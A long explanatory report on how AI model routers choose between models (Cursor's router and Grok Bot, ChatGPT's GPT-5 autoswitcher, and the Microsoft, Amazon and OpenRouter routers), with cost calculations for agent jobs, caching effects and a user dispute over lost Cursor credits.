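The user who started the thread *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5* had tried long prompts, short prompts, planning tasks and changing the optimization mode, but the router picked Grok every time. The user found this suspicious because Grok's owner was buying the company that made the router.

The staff member denied any bias and said that Grok 4.5 was often the best fit for the task and the available capacity. Balance and Intelligence also weren't available on individual plans, so changing the mode had no effect on those plans. That answer was reasonable for individual subscribers, but someone with an Enterprise account then reported the same result in all three modes, for everyone at the company, and said it was using up their budget much faster than the old Auto.

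A high share of Grok is what Cursor's design should produce, since Grok handles every turn that doesn't qualify for an upgrade. Never seeing another model is harder to explain. If Grok handled 80 percent of turns, the chance of getting it 30 times in a row would be

0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand, if the turns were independent. At a 95 percent share, the chance would be 21 percent. The Enterprise user didn't say how many requests the company had made, and people who see a normal mixture have little reason to post.

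A September help page from Cursor describes Intelligence as "picking among first-party models in the pool", which would mean only Grok and Composer. That would fit the Enterprise user's experience, but it conflicts with O'Keefe and Volkov's account and with the November billing rules, both of which include outside models. The help page's wording may be a mistake.

SpaceX has a motive to favour Grok. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that a stronger Grok would give SpaceX more control over cost and model supply. But the incentive varies with the billing. In Cost mode, the customer's weekly pool covers the request whichever model is used, so SpaceX saves money by using its own. In Balance mode, the customer pays extra for an outside model, while a Grok request uses capacity the customer has already bought.

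The best test would be to take a random sample of the requests the router sent to Grok and run them on the outside models as well. Independent developers could then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If the outside models were rarely better by enough to justify their price, Grok's share of the requests would be justified. If they often were, and the router still chose Grok when the budget allowed for a better model, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. Cursor already has most of what it needs to run this test.

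The rule that makes Grok mandatory deserves more suspicion than the forum complaints. Cursor lists three outside models that are cheaper than Grok for both input and output. They may not be good enough to serve as the default, but Cursor hasn't published a comparison. It also hasn't explained why a customer who blocks Grok can't keep the router with a weaker substitute.

### Compared with Grok Bot

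| | Cursor Router | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | Cost, Balance and Intelligence, depending on the plan | None |
| Company's allowlist | Applies on Enterprise plans, but blocking Grok 4.6 turns the router off | Doesn't apply |
| Serving model | Hidden by default in Balance and Intelligence; an administrator can show it | Not shown, with no setting to change this |
| Billing | Weekly pool in Cost; the serving model's list price in Balance and Intelligence | Weekly pool |

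Grok Bot's billing most resembles Cost mode. Under the current subscriptions, Grok Bot draws on the same weekly pool as the coding product, and xAI says that using Opus 5.5 doesn't change what the user pays. SpaceXSI therefore pays the difference when it sends a Bot's request to a more expensive outside model, whereas the customer pays it in Balance and Intelligence modes.

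## Routers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenRouter

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app, began choosing between models automatically in August 2025, and OpenAI has since removed that feature for most users. Public information about the feature shows how a router can go wrong in a consumer product. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenRouter offer routers to software developers, who have much more control over the choice of model than Grok Bot's users do.

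### How ChatGPT's router chose

Before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT had a crowded menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Even people who knew about the models often couldn't tell which one suited their question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. GPT-5 replaced the menu with "a single auto-switching system", in the words of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

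The single name covered two main models. A fast one answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, handled the harder ones. Both were OpenAI's own, so the router did not choose among rival companies' models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published with the model, lists four signals that the router used: the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user explicitly asked for. Writing "think hard about this" in a message counted as an explicit request, so users could influence the choice of model without opening a menu.

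OpenAI kept training the router on data from real conversations, including when people switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Switching is a useful signal because when someone gets a poor answer from the fast model and then selects the reasoning model, the router probably chose the wrong model. Grok Bot has no model picker, so SpaceXSI can't collect that signal and would have to rely on others, such as how often users correct a Bot.

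Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. A disappointing answer could therefore occur because the router had misclassified the question or because the user had reached the limit.

Paying subscribers could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, from a much shorter menu. Developers could also call it directly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the router chose correctly or how it compared with random assignment.

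### The launch-day fault

GPT-5's router broke on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025) reproduces the post.

Altman didn't say which model answered questions in the meantime. Most likely the fast model answered them all, which would have made answers to hard questions worse while the app seemed to be working normally. People trying GPT-5 for the first time had no obvious way to tell a broken router from a weak model, and many blamed the model.

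Altman also said that OpenAI was changing the "decision boundary", the dividing line between questions for the fast model and questions for the reasoning model, so that people would get the right model more often. Presumably, the router had been sending too many questions to the wrong model even when it worked.

Some of the anger had little to do with routing, since even a perfect router would not have satisfied people who missed GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o and several other models on the day it launched GPT-5. According to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a question-and-answer thread with OpenAI's staff.

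Other complaints were about the router itself. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by thezvi, includes several, among them one from a user who called it "a total mistake" that "just means I have to pick thinking for everything". If enough users did that, it would defeat the purpose of the router, because even their trivial questions would go to the slow, expensive model. The posts don't show how common this reaction was, since they come only from people who felt strongly enough to write.

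Some users suspected OpenAI of deceiving them, according to Fortune (2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab has studied model routing, told Fortune that OpenAI's router might sometimes be sending parts of the same query to different models, but couldn't confirm it.

Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on reasoning manually. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) also reported a promise of more access to reasoning. On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI gave users a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking, and put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying subscribers. In September it let most paying users set how long GPT-5 Thinking worked on a question, because some users had found the model too slow.

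If Cursor's model selection failed for an afternoon, Grok Bot's users couldn't switch to a better model or see from the app that a different one was answering. The consequences could also be worse than in a chat app, because a Bot may have updated a customer database before anyone notices that its work is poor.

### Switching for safety

In autumn 2025, OpenAI was also using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where someone showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. Such messages can be short and simple, so a router based only on complexity would probably send them to the fast model.

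On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began sending these conversations to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to get people an answer sooner. It had trained that model to handle them as well as the reasoning model did. A routing rule can go out of date when one of the models improves, even if the requests stay the same.

ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active if they asked, though they would have to suspect a switch before asking. Grok Bot's documentation contains no promise that it will do the same.

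### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI announced the change in a note at the end of the entry for a new model, GPT-5.2, and The Decoder described the removal as quiet. From then on, these users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice".

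The Decoder, drawing on reporting by WIRED, gave a less flattering reason. It cited a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations could be true, since people who dislike waiting may stop coming back. But the claim about daily use rests on one unnamed source and came without figures.

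Cost was probably a factor as well. Soon after the launch, Altman said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. These figures may be shares of messages or of people. If those for free users were shares of messages, and a reasoning answer cost, for illustration, ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost of a free message would have risen by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times the cost of a fast answer. OpenAI would have had to cover the increase itself, because free users pay nothing.

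Altman's numbers also suggest that the router did much of what OpenAI built it to do. Very few free users had been choosing a reasoning model, and the router gave one to many more of them. Even a router that judged difficulty perfectly would have made those people wait and raised OpenAI's costs. Research on routing usually measures accuracy against price, but how long people will wait seems to have mattered at least as much here.

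Waiting should be a smaller problem for Grok Bot because much of its work runs in the background. Someone who gets an inbox digest at eight won't care whether it took two minutes or ten to prepare. The cost problem is harder to avoid, because SpaceXSI also pays the difference when a Bot uses a more expensive outside model.

Subscribers to Plus and Pro, the most expensive personal plan, kept automatic switching for another nine months, though OpenAI made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved Auto from the main menu to a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it simplified the menu again and let users decide whether Instant could switch up to Medium, its new name for the standard level of reasoning. On 14 September it retired automatic switching for both plans, without giving a reason in the release notes. A little over three weeks later, Musk promised that Grok Bot would route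 requests by difficulty.

### How ChatGPT selects a model now

On 7 October 2026, the day of Musk's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users set a slider to Instant, Medium, High or Extra High. All four levels use GPT-6 Sol, with longer reasoning at the higher ones. A fifth level, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra.

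This is close to what OpenAI planned in 2025, when it said it would combine its fast and reasoning models into one. In most ChatGPT plans, however, users now choose how much the model thinks about a question.

| Plan | Does Instant add reasoning to hard questions by itself? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Select Think |
| Plus and Pro | No | Choose a higher level |
| Business | Yes | Turn it off, or choose a higher level |
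| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | Choose any level the organisation allows |

ChatGPT can still switch models on Plus and Pro for safety reasons. But typing "think harder", which worked in 2025, no longer makes it switch, as OpenAI explained in the October edition of the same help page.

The official pages are inconsistent about which model Free and Go users get. The release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna, while the November help page lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the small model in both families.

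Business is the exception among the plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting called "Higher intelligence", which lets ChatGPT add reasoning while Instant is selected. The extra reasoning can count against the user's limited reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant. So an employee who leaves the menu on Instant could use up the allowance before a difficult job comes up.

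Large organisations lost automatic switching only recently. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* still explained where administrators could find the controls for automatic routing. According to a later edition, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, only workspaces with medical routing switch models based on a request's difficulty, though older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. Administrators can check which models each member is allowed to use.

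ChatGPT also still uses fallbacks. When a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT continues with GPT-5.6 at Medium. The user may get a weaker answer, but the rule is public and doesn't depend on software estimating how hard the question is.

People may not use the manual controls well. When OpenAI introduced the slider in August, The Decoder noted that users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher and doubted that more settings would help. Altman's figures support that doubt. Before the router, 7 percent of Plus use and less than 1 percent of free use involved a reasoning model.

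OpenAI's closest product to Grok Bot is "dots", which it launched on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra powers it. A dot may use other models for some steps, but customers know the agent's main model and which company made it. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, users select the model from a list. OpenAI therefore tells its agent customers more about the model than SpaceXSI does, but it offers them only its own models.

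### Microsoft's router across rival companies

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud platform for building AI software. A developer can send a prompt to its model router as if it were a single model and get an answer from whichever model the router selects. Microsoft describes the router as a small model, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, that predicts from each prompt which language model will do best.

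Of the routers compared here, Microsoft's most resembles what Musk described, because it already chooses among competitors' language models. By mid-2026 its pool included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, as well as xAI's Grok 4. The newest additions Microsoft lists include GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, the model Musk named.

Developers have to deploy the Claude models on Microsoft's list separately in the same account before the router can select them. InfoQ (2026) noted this in August, when Claude Opus 4.8 joined the pool. If a developer includes Claude in a custom selection without deploying it first, the setup fails with an error.

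Microsoft says its router has three modes. Cost favours lightweight models for simpler tasks, Quality looks for the most accurate model, and Balanced, the default, weighs accuracy against cost. Musk's two October posts would correspond to different modes, since "the best outcome" sounds like Quality, while using small models for simple questions sounds more like Cost or Balanced. Microsoft lets customers choose among these aims, whereas Grok Bot's users can't tell which one its router follows. Microsoft also says that Cost mode saves money without reducing "baseline accuracy", but that describes the goal, not a test result.

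Microsoft lets customers restrict the pool to models they choose, and new models join that selection only if the customer explicitly adds them. The accounting firm whose contract allowed only two AI companies could use this setting to keep out other suppliers, but Grok Bot gives it no such control.

Microsoft adds models to a router version after releasing it, so the version dated 18 November 2025 came to include models from 2026. If a customer doesn't restrict the pool of models, a prompt that went to one company's model in January could go to another's in June, even though the customer hadn't changed anything.

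The router also chooses a model based only on text. According to InfoQ, it accepts images but ignores them when choosing, and it doesn't support audio. If someone attached a photo of a handwritten ledger and asked "Is this right?", the router would choose a model based on those three simple words alone. Grok Bot's users often attach files, so a text-only router would suit it poorly unless other software first described their contents.

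Microsoft charges for the text the router reads, on top of the answering model's price. This charge can become significant for an agent, which resends its whole history at every step. The hypothetical 30-call job described earlier uses 1.17 million input tokens. Assuming a routing charge of 10 cents per million tokens, routing would add about 12 cents. That is 5 percent of the job's $2.39 cost without caching, or 16 percent of its 74-cent cost with full caching if the routing charge isn't discounted for cached text.

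### Amazon's router within one model family

Intelligent Prompt Routing in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, offers a much narrower choice between two models from the same family, such as a small and a large Claude. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, previewed the feature in December 2024 and released the full version on 22 April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025). Each router is still limited to one family, according to AWS's current guide, *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*.

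The supported models are old. AWS lists Claude models no newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova. LLM Reference checked the product on 29 October 2026 and found the same families and versions. A developer who wants Opus 5.5 for difficult requests would apparently have to build a router or use another company's.

According to AWS's *Use Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing for cost and latency benefits*, Amazon Bedrock's router predicts how good each model's response to a request would be, then weighs the predictions against cost. Developers can use a ready-made router or configure their own by choosing two models, the routing criteria and a fallback model.

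AWS advertises savings of up to 30 percent without a loss of accuracy. AWS News' *Use Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing for cost and latency benefits* (2025) reports savings of up to 56 percent in the company's internal tests. Both figures are best cases, and the actual saving depends on how many requests the small model can handle and on the price gap between the two models. AWS has optimised the router for English prompts, so a company that serves customers in Korean may not get the same result.

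The router has its own fee, which LLM Reference gives as $1 per 1,000 requests, or a tenth of a cent each. Routing saves money only if the average saving on model prices exceeds that fee. If the router sends a share *p* of requests to the large model, which costs *l* per request compared with *s* for the small one, the condition is

(1 − *p*)(*l* − *s*) > $0.001.

If 30 percent of requests go to the large model, routing saves money only when the two models' prices differ by more than about 0.14 cents per request. For very short messages, the difference might be smaller than that. For long ones the fee hardly matters, and routing the 30-call job would cost only 3 cents however much text it contained. Amazon's flat fee therefore suits agents better than a charge based on the amount of text, at least for jobs with long histories.

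Speed shouldn't be a problem for agents either. The router adds about 85 milliseconds to each request, according to AWS News, so an agent that makes 30 calls would take about two and a half seconds longer.

The restriction to one family helps companies that worry about who supplies their AI. A customer who configures a router with two Claude models knows that an Anthropic model will answer every request. Grok Bot might find a better model in a wider pool, but its customers can't rule out any supplier in that pool.

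### OpenRouter and the name in the response

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account and one programming interface. Developers can name a model themselves or use the automatic router, which picks one for each prompt. As of early 2026, a separate company that specialises in routing, Not Diamond, made the selection. Developers could restrict the pool to particular models or companies. OpenRouter charged the selected model's normal price and no fee for routing.

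An outside routing company may be one more business that handles the customer's data, because whoever selects the model needs the prompt or at least some information derived from it. In Grok Bot, Cursor's servers make the selection, and they already receive the prompt.

There is little independent evidence that OpenRouter's router chooses models well. It did much worse than GPT-5 alone in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, though with a different pool of models. A developer could have done better on those questions by using one strong model for all of them, but would probably have paid more for the easy ones.

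OpenRouter makes it easy to check which model the router chose, because each response includes the model's name in a field that a program can read and store. Microsoft's router returns the name in the same way, and Amazon can include it in a trace attached to the response. A developer who sees a run of bad answers can check whether they came from one model and, if the product allows it, remove that model from the pool.

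SpaceXSI could give Grok Bot's users the same information without adding a model picker. Until this autumn, Grok Bot's usage records for companies listed the model that served each request, so Cursor has had a way to match requests to models.

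## What routing does to the bill for an agent

Grok Bot's subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so they don't see a separate charge when Cursor's servers choose an expensive model over a cheap one. The choice can still cost them money if it uses up their allowance sooner, or if they keep working after the allowance runs out.

### Plans, pools and limits

On 12 October 2026, five days after Musk's announcement, SpaceXSI began selling a single subscription that covers Grok, Grok Bot, the Cursor coding product and X's paid features. The prices and allowances below come from SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), and the last column comes from Cursor's *Plans and billing*.

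| Plan | Monthly price | Included use | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | No |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Yes |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Yes |

Ultra includes 12.5 times as much use as Premium for less than seven times the price, so each dollar buys nearly twice as much. The announcement doesn't give the base amount in tokens or dollars. *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, criticized Grok Bot's earlier weekly allowance for the same omission.

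Grok Bot, the coding product and the Grok apps share one weekly allowance, so coding with Grok leaves less for Bots. Unused allowance doesn't carry over. When the allowance runs out, Grok Bot draws on prepaid credit, which lasts 365 days from purchase, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. Users can turn on Auto Top-up to buy more credit automatically. They can also set a monthly limit on the extra spending.

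Customers who stayed on an older Cursor plan have a separate weekly limit for Grok Bot. When they reach it, a Bot stops unless they have enabled on-demand usage, which Cursor bills to the account. On older Teams plans, on-demand usage is on by default. A customer can also link a SuperGrok subscription to a Cursor account, but the two allowances aren't combined, so someone who pays for both Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy gets no more Grok Bot use than with either one alone.

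A Bot that is already working when the account reaches its monthly limit on on-demand usage can finish its run, and the customer pays for the excess. Suppose the limit is $20, the customer has spent $19, and three Bots are each partway through a job with $5 of work left. On-demand spending could reach $34 that month. Cursor states this rule for the older plans but doesn't say whether the limit on prepaid credit works the same way.

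Users might also pay more for extra use when the router picks a costlier model. The official August documentation, as quoted by eesel AI, based these on-demand charges on "model and token cost" and on which model served the request. xAI's November FAQ says that using Opus 5.5 doesn't change what the user pays, but xAI hasn't made clear whether this covers extra use as well as the weekly pool. If it does, the August rule no longer applies to Opus 5.5.

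Cloud Agents are billed differently. On the older plans, their work counts against the customer's ordinary Cursor allowance, according to the staff reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*. Under The X Subscription, outside models in the coding product are charged to prepaid credit at list price. A user who tells a Bot to have a Cloud Agent use Opus 5.5 should therefore expect to pay for it, even though the Bot can run on Opus 5.5 at no extra charge.

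### A 40-call job, with and without caching

Suppose a Bot needs 40 calls to reconcile two sets of accounts, and each call has an average of 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The job uses 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens in all. On Opus 5.5, without caching, it costs

2,000,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 40,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $8.80.

The job costs $4.24 on Grok 4.7. If a router sends 12 of the calls (30 percent) to Opus and the rest to Grok, the job costs $5.61, which is 36 percent less than using Opus for every call.

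Those figures make routing look better than it is. They leave out the prompt cache, which can supply most of an agent's input at a much lower price. These are the prices per million tokens, from Anthropic and Cursor:

| Model | New input, stored for reuse | Input read from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6 |

Anthropic's $5 price includes five minutes of storage, and an hour of storage costs $8. Cursor lists no separate storage price for Grok, so the table uses the ordinary input price.

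If the first call has 11,000 input tokens and each later call adds 2,000, the average stays at 50,000. One model doing the whole job would then process 89,000 tokens for the first time and read the other 1.91 million from the cache. The job would cost $1.63 on Opus, 18 percent more than the $1.37 it would cost on Grok. Without caching, Opus would cost more than twice as much as Grok.

From about the 30th call, a step costs slightly less on Opus than on Grok, because Opus's cached input is cheaper and cached input makes up more of each call as the job goes on. Sending the last few easy steps to Grok to save money would therefore increase the bill.

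Changing models makes this worse, because one model can't use another's cache. By the 21st call, the input is 51,000 tokens long. If Opus has handled the job from the start, the input for that call costs about 2 cents. If the router switches from Grok to Opus at that call, the input costs 25.5 cents, because Opus has to process all of it without a cache.

| Models used for the 40 calls | Without caching | With caching |
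|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 only | $8.80 | $1.63 |
| Grok 4.7 only | $4.24 | $1.37 |
| Opus for every third call (12 in all), Grok for the rest | $5.61 | $1.76 |
| Opus for the first 12 calls, then Grok | $4.94 | $1.62 |
| Opus for every third call (12 in all), Claude Haiku 5.5 for the rest | $2.79 | $0.80 |

With caching, alternating between Opus and Grok costs more than using Opus throughout. The $1.76 figure depends on each model's cache still being available whenever the router returns to it. If the caches expired at every switch, the job would cost about $5.11. Keeping the Opus calls together at the start avoids most of the waste, but saves only a cent compared with using Opus for everything.

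Routing saves much more when the small model is very cheap. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a fortieth of Opus's price. Mixing it with Opus halves the cost of the job, even counting the extra input tokens. Routing by difficulty could save SpaceXSI a lot if Musk's "small, fast models" are in this price range, but it probably won't if the cheap model is Grok 4.7, at least at list prices.

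These calculations assume that every model needs the same number of calls. If Grok needed 45 calls to finish what Opus did in 40, Grok would cost more.

The cache price also helps explain Anthropic's estimate that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, although its input and output prices are only 20 percent lower. Cache reads cost $0.50 per million tokens on Opus 5 and $0.20 on Opus 5.5. The 40-call job costs $2.51 on Opus 5 and $1.63 on Opus 5.5, or 35 percent less.

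### The dispute over missing credits

In August and September 2026, some Grok Bot users reported losing Cursor credits while they still had weekly allowance left. The fullest account is in the forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*. The user who started the thread gave a Bot some long tasks and then noticed many requests to Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, at settings the user hadn't selected in Cursor. The credits stopped falling when the user stopped the Bot.

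Another user reported that Grok Bot had used 52 million Claude Opus tokens when the weekly meter was at 38 percent. Others described similar charges, including one who noticed Opus 5 after asking for help with a coding project.

A Cursor staff member first replied that this was expected behaviour. The staff member said Grok Bot had used up its weekly pool and started drawing on the account's credits. When those ran out, it would use on-demand billing if the user had enabled it. The unfamiliar names were models that Grok Bot had picked on Cursor's servers.

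If the names in that reply were right, Grok Bot was already using both Claude and Grok around the start of September, about five weeks before Musk announced that it would use rivals' models.

The user who had started the thread disputed the explanation, saying that about $100 of credit had disappeared while the weekly meter rose from 0 to 75 percent, and that the whole $275 was gone by the time it reached 100. These figures aren't entirely consistent with a later post, in which the user gave the balance as $150 after a loss of "around $100". But in both versions the credits were falling well before the weekly allowance ran out.

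The staff member then accepted that the first explanation was wrong for this account, and said instead that other Cursor features had used the credits, because Max mode (a premium setting for models), Cloud Agents and BugBot (a code reviewer) all bill separately from Grok Bot's weekly pool. Grok Bot's subagents, the helpers it starts for parts of a job, were supposed to use the weekly pool.

This didn't fit the user's account either. The user had already denied starting any Cloud Agents, and now said they hadn't used Cursor at all during the trial of Grok Bot. They suspected that the Bots had found a way to use Claude models that Cursor didn't count as Grok Bot usage.

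A Bot might have started a Cloud Agent without the user noticing, or Cursor's billing system might have charged the Bot's own calls to the wrong balance. Both explanations are consistent with the losses stopping when the Bot did. Cursor could determine which is right by matching each charge to the agent that made the request, but no one posted the result of such a check.

The staff member offered to have a person review the case after the user complained that support had sent an AI-generated reply. Someone else later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem "few days ago", but no staff member confirmed a fix in the thread. The original user cancelled the subscription and wrote that the $275 remained unresolved. It is unclear what caused the losses, how many people they affected, or whether anyone got a refund.

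The users spotted the problem because their dashboards named the models. Grok Bot's company usage records no longer name them, so an administrator would now have a harder time spotting the same mistake.

### Whether SpaceXSI subsidizes Claude

新智元 claimed in October that SpaceXSI was covering the cost of Opus 5.5 for its users. The article relied on an unnamed commenter, who said that the bill went to Musk and that the subsidy grew with use. It also cited unnamed industry insiders, who thought this was an early tactic to win users and that SpaceXSI might offer fewer models once costs rose. None of them gave figures for what SpaceXSI paid.

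Part of the claim is probably right, because the weekly pool covers a Bot's use of Claude as well as Grok. But the extra cost to SpaceXSI is unknown. At list prices with caching, it would be about 25 cents for the 40-call job. The actual figure would be smaller if Anthropic gives SpaceXSI a discount, or larger if SpaceXSI can run Grok for much less than it charges developers.

But running Grok isn't free for SpaceX, because the company could rent the same chips to someone else. According to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Musk told analysts in October that companies looking for computing power "hounded" SpaceX "relentlessly". He said SpaceX aimed to split its capacity equally between its own AI products and outside customers. When a Bot runs on Claude, SpaceXSI pays Anthropic but may have more capacity left to rent out.

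It is unclear whether subscriptions cover the cost of Grok Bot. On 1 November, a user who had run out of allowance four days early asked Musk for a reset. Musk answered that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". This is the best evidence that SpaceXSI was selling Grok Bot too cheaply, but he didn't mention Claude or say whether costs exceeded revenue. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull" after usage cuts* (2026) noted that he had disclosed no exact figures for costs or revenue.

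Claude may not be the main reason for the cost. A Premium subscription brings in about $6.92 a week, which at list prices with caching pays for four of the 40-call jobs on Opus or five on Grok. With either model, a user who ran one such job a day would cost more than the subscription brings in. SpaceXSI's actual costs are probably lower than list prices, but the subscription also has to pay for the Grok apps, coding and X.

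Another user's screenshots suggest how generous the earlier allowances were. In the forum thread *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Cursor Pro subscriber reported $69.94 of Grok Bot use with the weekly meter at 35 percent, and calculated that a full week's allowance would be worth about $200. A staff member said the percentage was accurate and that the $69.94 hadn't come out of the plan's $20 monthly credit for outside models, but didn't confirm the $200 estimate. If the estimate was right and the dashboard used list prices, the plan included more than $800 of agent use a month.

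Like Grok Bot, other AI products have subscription prices far below the list price of the usage they include. According to a June analysis cited by TechSpot, full use of a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription would cost $14,000 in API charges. Figures like these exaggerate the company's loss, because few subscribers use their full allowance and the company's own costs are lower than its list prices.

SpaceX's accounts also don't show whether Grok Bot makes money. Its AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, but much of its revenue growth came from leasing data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Osmonbekov reported. The division could be profiting from those leases while losing money on Grok Bot.

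In the days before Musk's reply, many users complained that their allowances were running out unusually fast. One reported going from 56 percent to 100 percent in an hour, and another claimed that Grok Bot had in effect become three times as expensive. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* concluded that Musk had deliberately reduced the limits, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) noted that he hadn't clarified whether the cause was the limits, the accounting or a display error. A deliberate cut is the more natural reading, since Musk answered a complaint about running out by citing high costs.

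If SpaceXSI did cut the allowances, users bore some of the cost by getting less for the same price. Nobody has shown that Opus 5.5 was the reason. According to SpaceX, Grok Bot's paid weekly users had doubled in a month to 800,000, and each was using it more. New subscribers bring in more revenue, but existing subscribers who give their Bots more work don't unless they upgrade or pay for extra use.

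### Cost control in two other products

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for developers who want to run agents on its servers. It has no router, so the developer chooses the model and pays its list price, plus 8 cents per hour while the agent is running. The hourly charge doesn't apply while the agent waits for a message or an approval. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, or about 43 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache.

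Developers can choose the model, which gives them far more control over cost than Grok Bot's users have. With caching, and before the hourly charge, the 40-call job would cost $1.63 on Opus 5.5, 81 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 5 cents on Haiku 5.5, if all three could do it in the same number of calls. Developers can also limit how much text an agent takes from a web page, and each response includes a token count that they could use to build their own alerts. But they have no weekly allowance to cap their spending, and an agent that gets stuck in a loop costs them money from the first call.

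Cursor's coding product lets users choose a model but rewards them for letting the company choose. In Cost mode, the router picks the model and the request draws on the user's included pool, whereas picking an outside model by hand uses prepaid credit. This is better for the user than a small percentage discount, because the company takes the risk that the router will pick an expensive model.

The coding product also has spending limits and a dashboard that shows the cost of each request. The editor notifies users when they reach their included limit. Individual subscribers can connect their own account with a model supplier, which then bills them directly. Users may still see unexpected charges, because a subagent can run on a named outside model while the menu shows Auto or Grok, and Cursor bills that work at the outside model's list price.

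### How to limit spending on Grok Bot

On The X Subscription, the safest approach is to buy no prepaid credit and leave Auto Top-up off, so the Bots have nothing to spend once the weekly pool runs out. Someone who sometimes needs more can buy a small amount of credit and set a low monthly limit. Credit a Bot has used is non-refundable.

On an older Cursor plan, users can turn off on-demand usage under Usage & Billing in Grok Bot's settings. Administrators of older Teams plans should check this setting first, because it is on by default. One Cursor staff member told a user that a $0 on-demand limit would "fully prevent" spillover, but the staff member in the credit dispute warned that such a limit wouldn't protect promotional or referral credits. Anyone with these credits should pause long-running Bots before the weekly meter reaches 100 percent.

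Grok 4.7 and Composer 2.5 both draw on the included allowance. Users who don't want to pay for outside models in coding work can set either one as their Cloud Agent default and avoid naming an outside model in requests to a Bot.

The biggest savings probably come from giving the Bots less to do. A routine that checks a mailbox every hour runs 168 times a week, while one that checks it each weekday morning runs five times. Long files are expensive too. Anthropic estimates that a typical web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000, and an agent may process the whole paper again at every later step. If the Bot needs only one table from the paper, attaching only the page with that table is cheaper.

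A user can estimate how much of the weekly allowance a large job will use by first running a small part of it and checking how far the meter moves. If ten invoices use 2 percent of the allowance, 500 similar ones would use it all. Screenshots of the meter and the credit balance before and after the test would also give the user evidence to show support if the two don't match.
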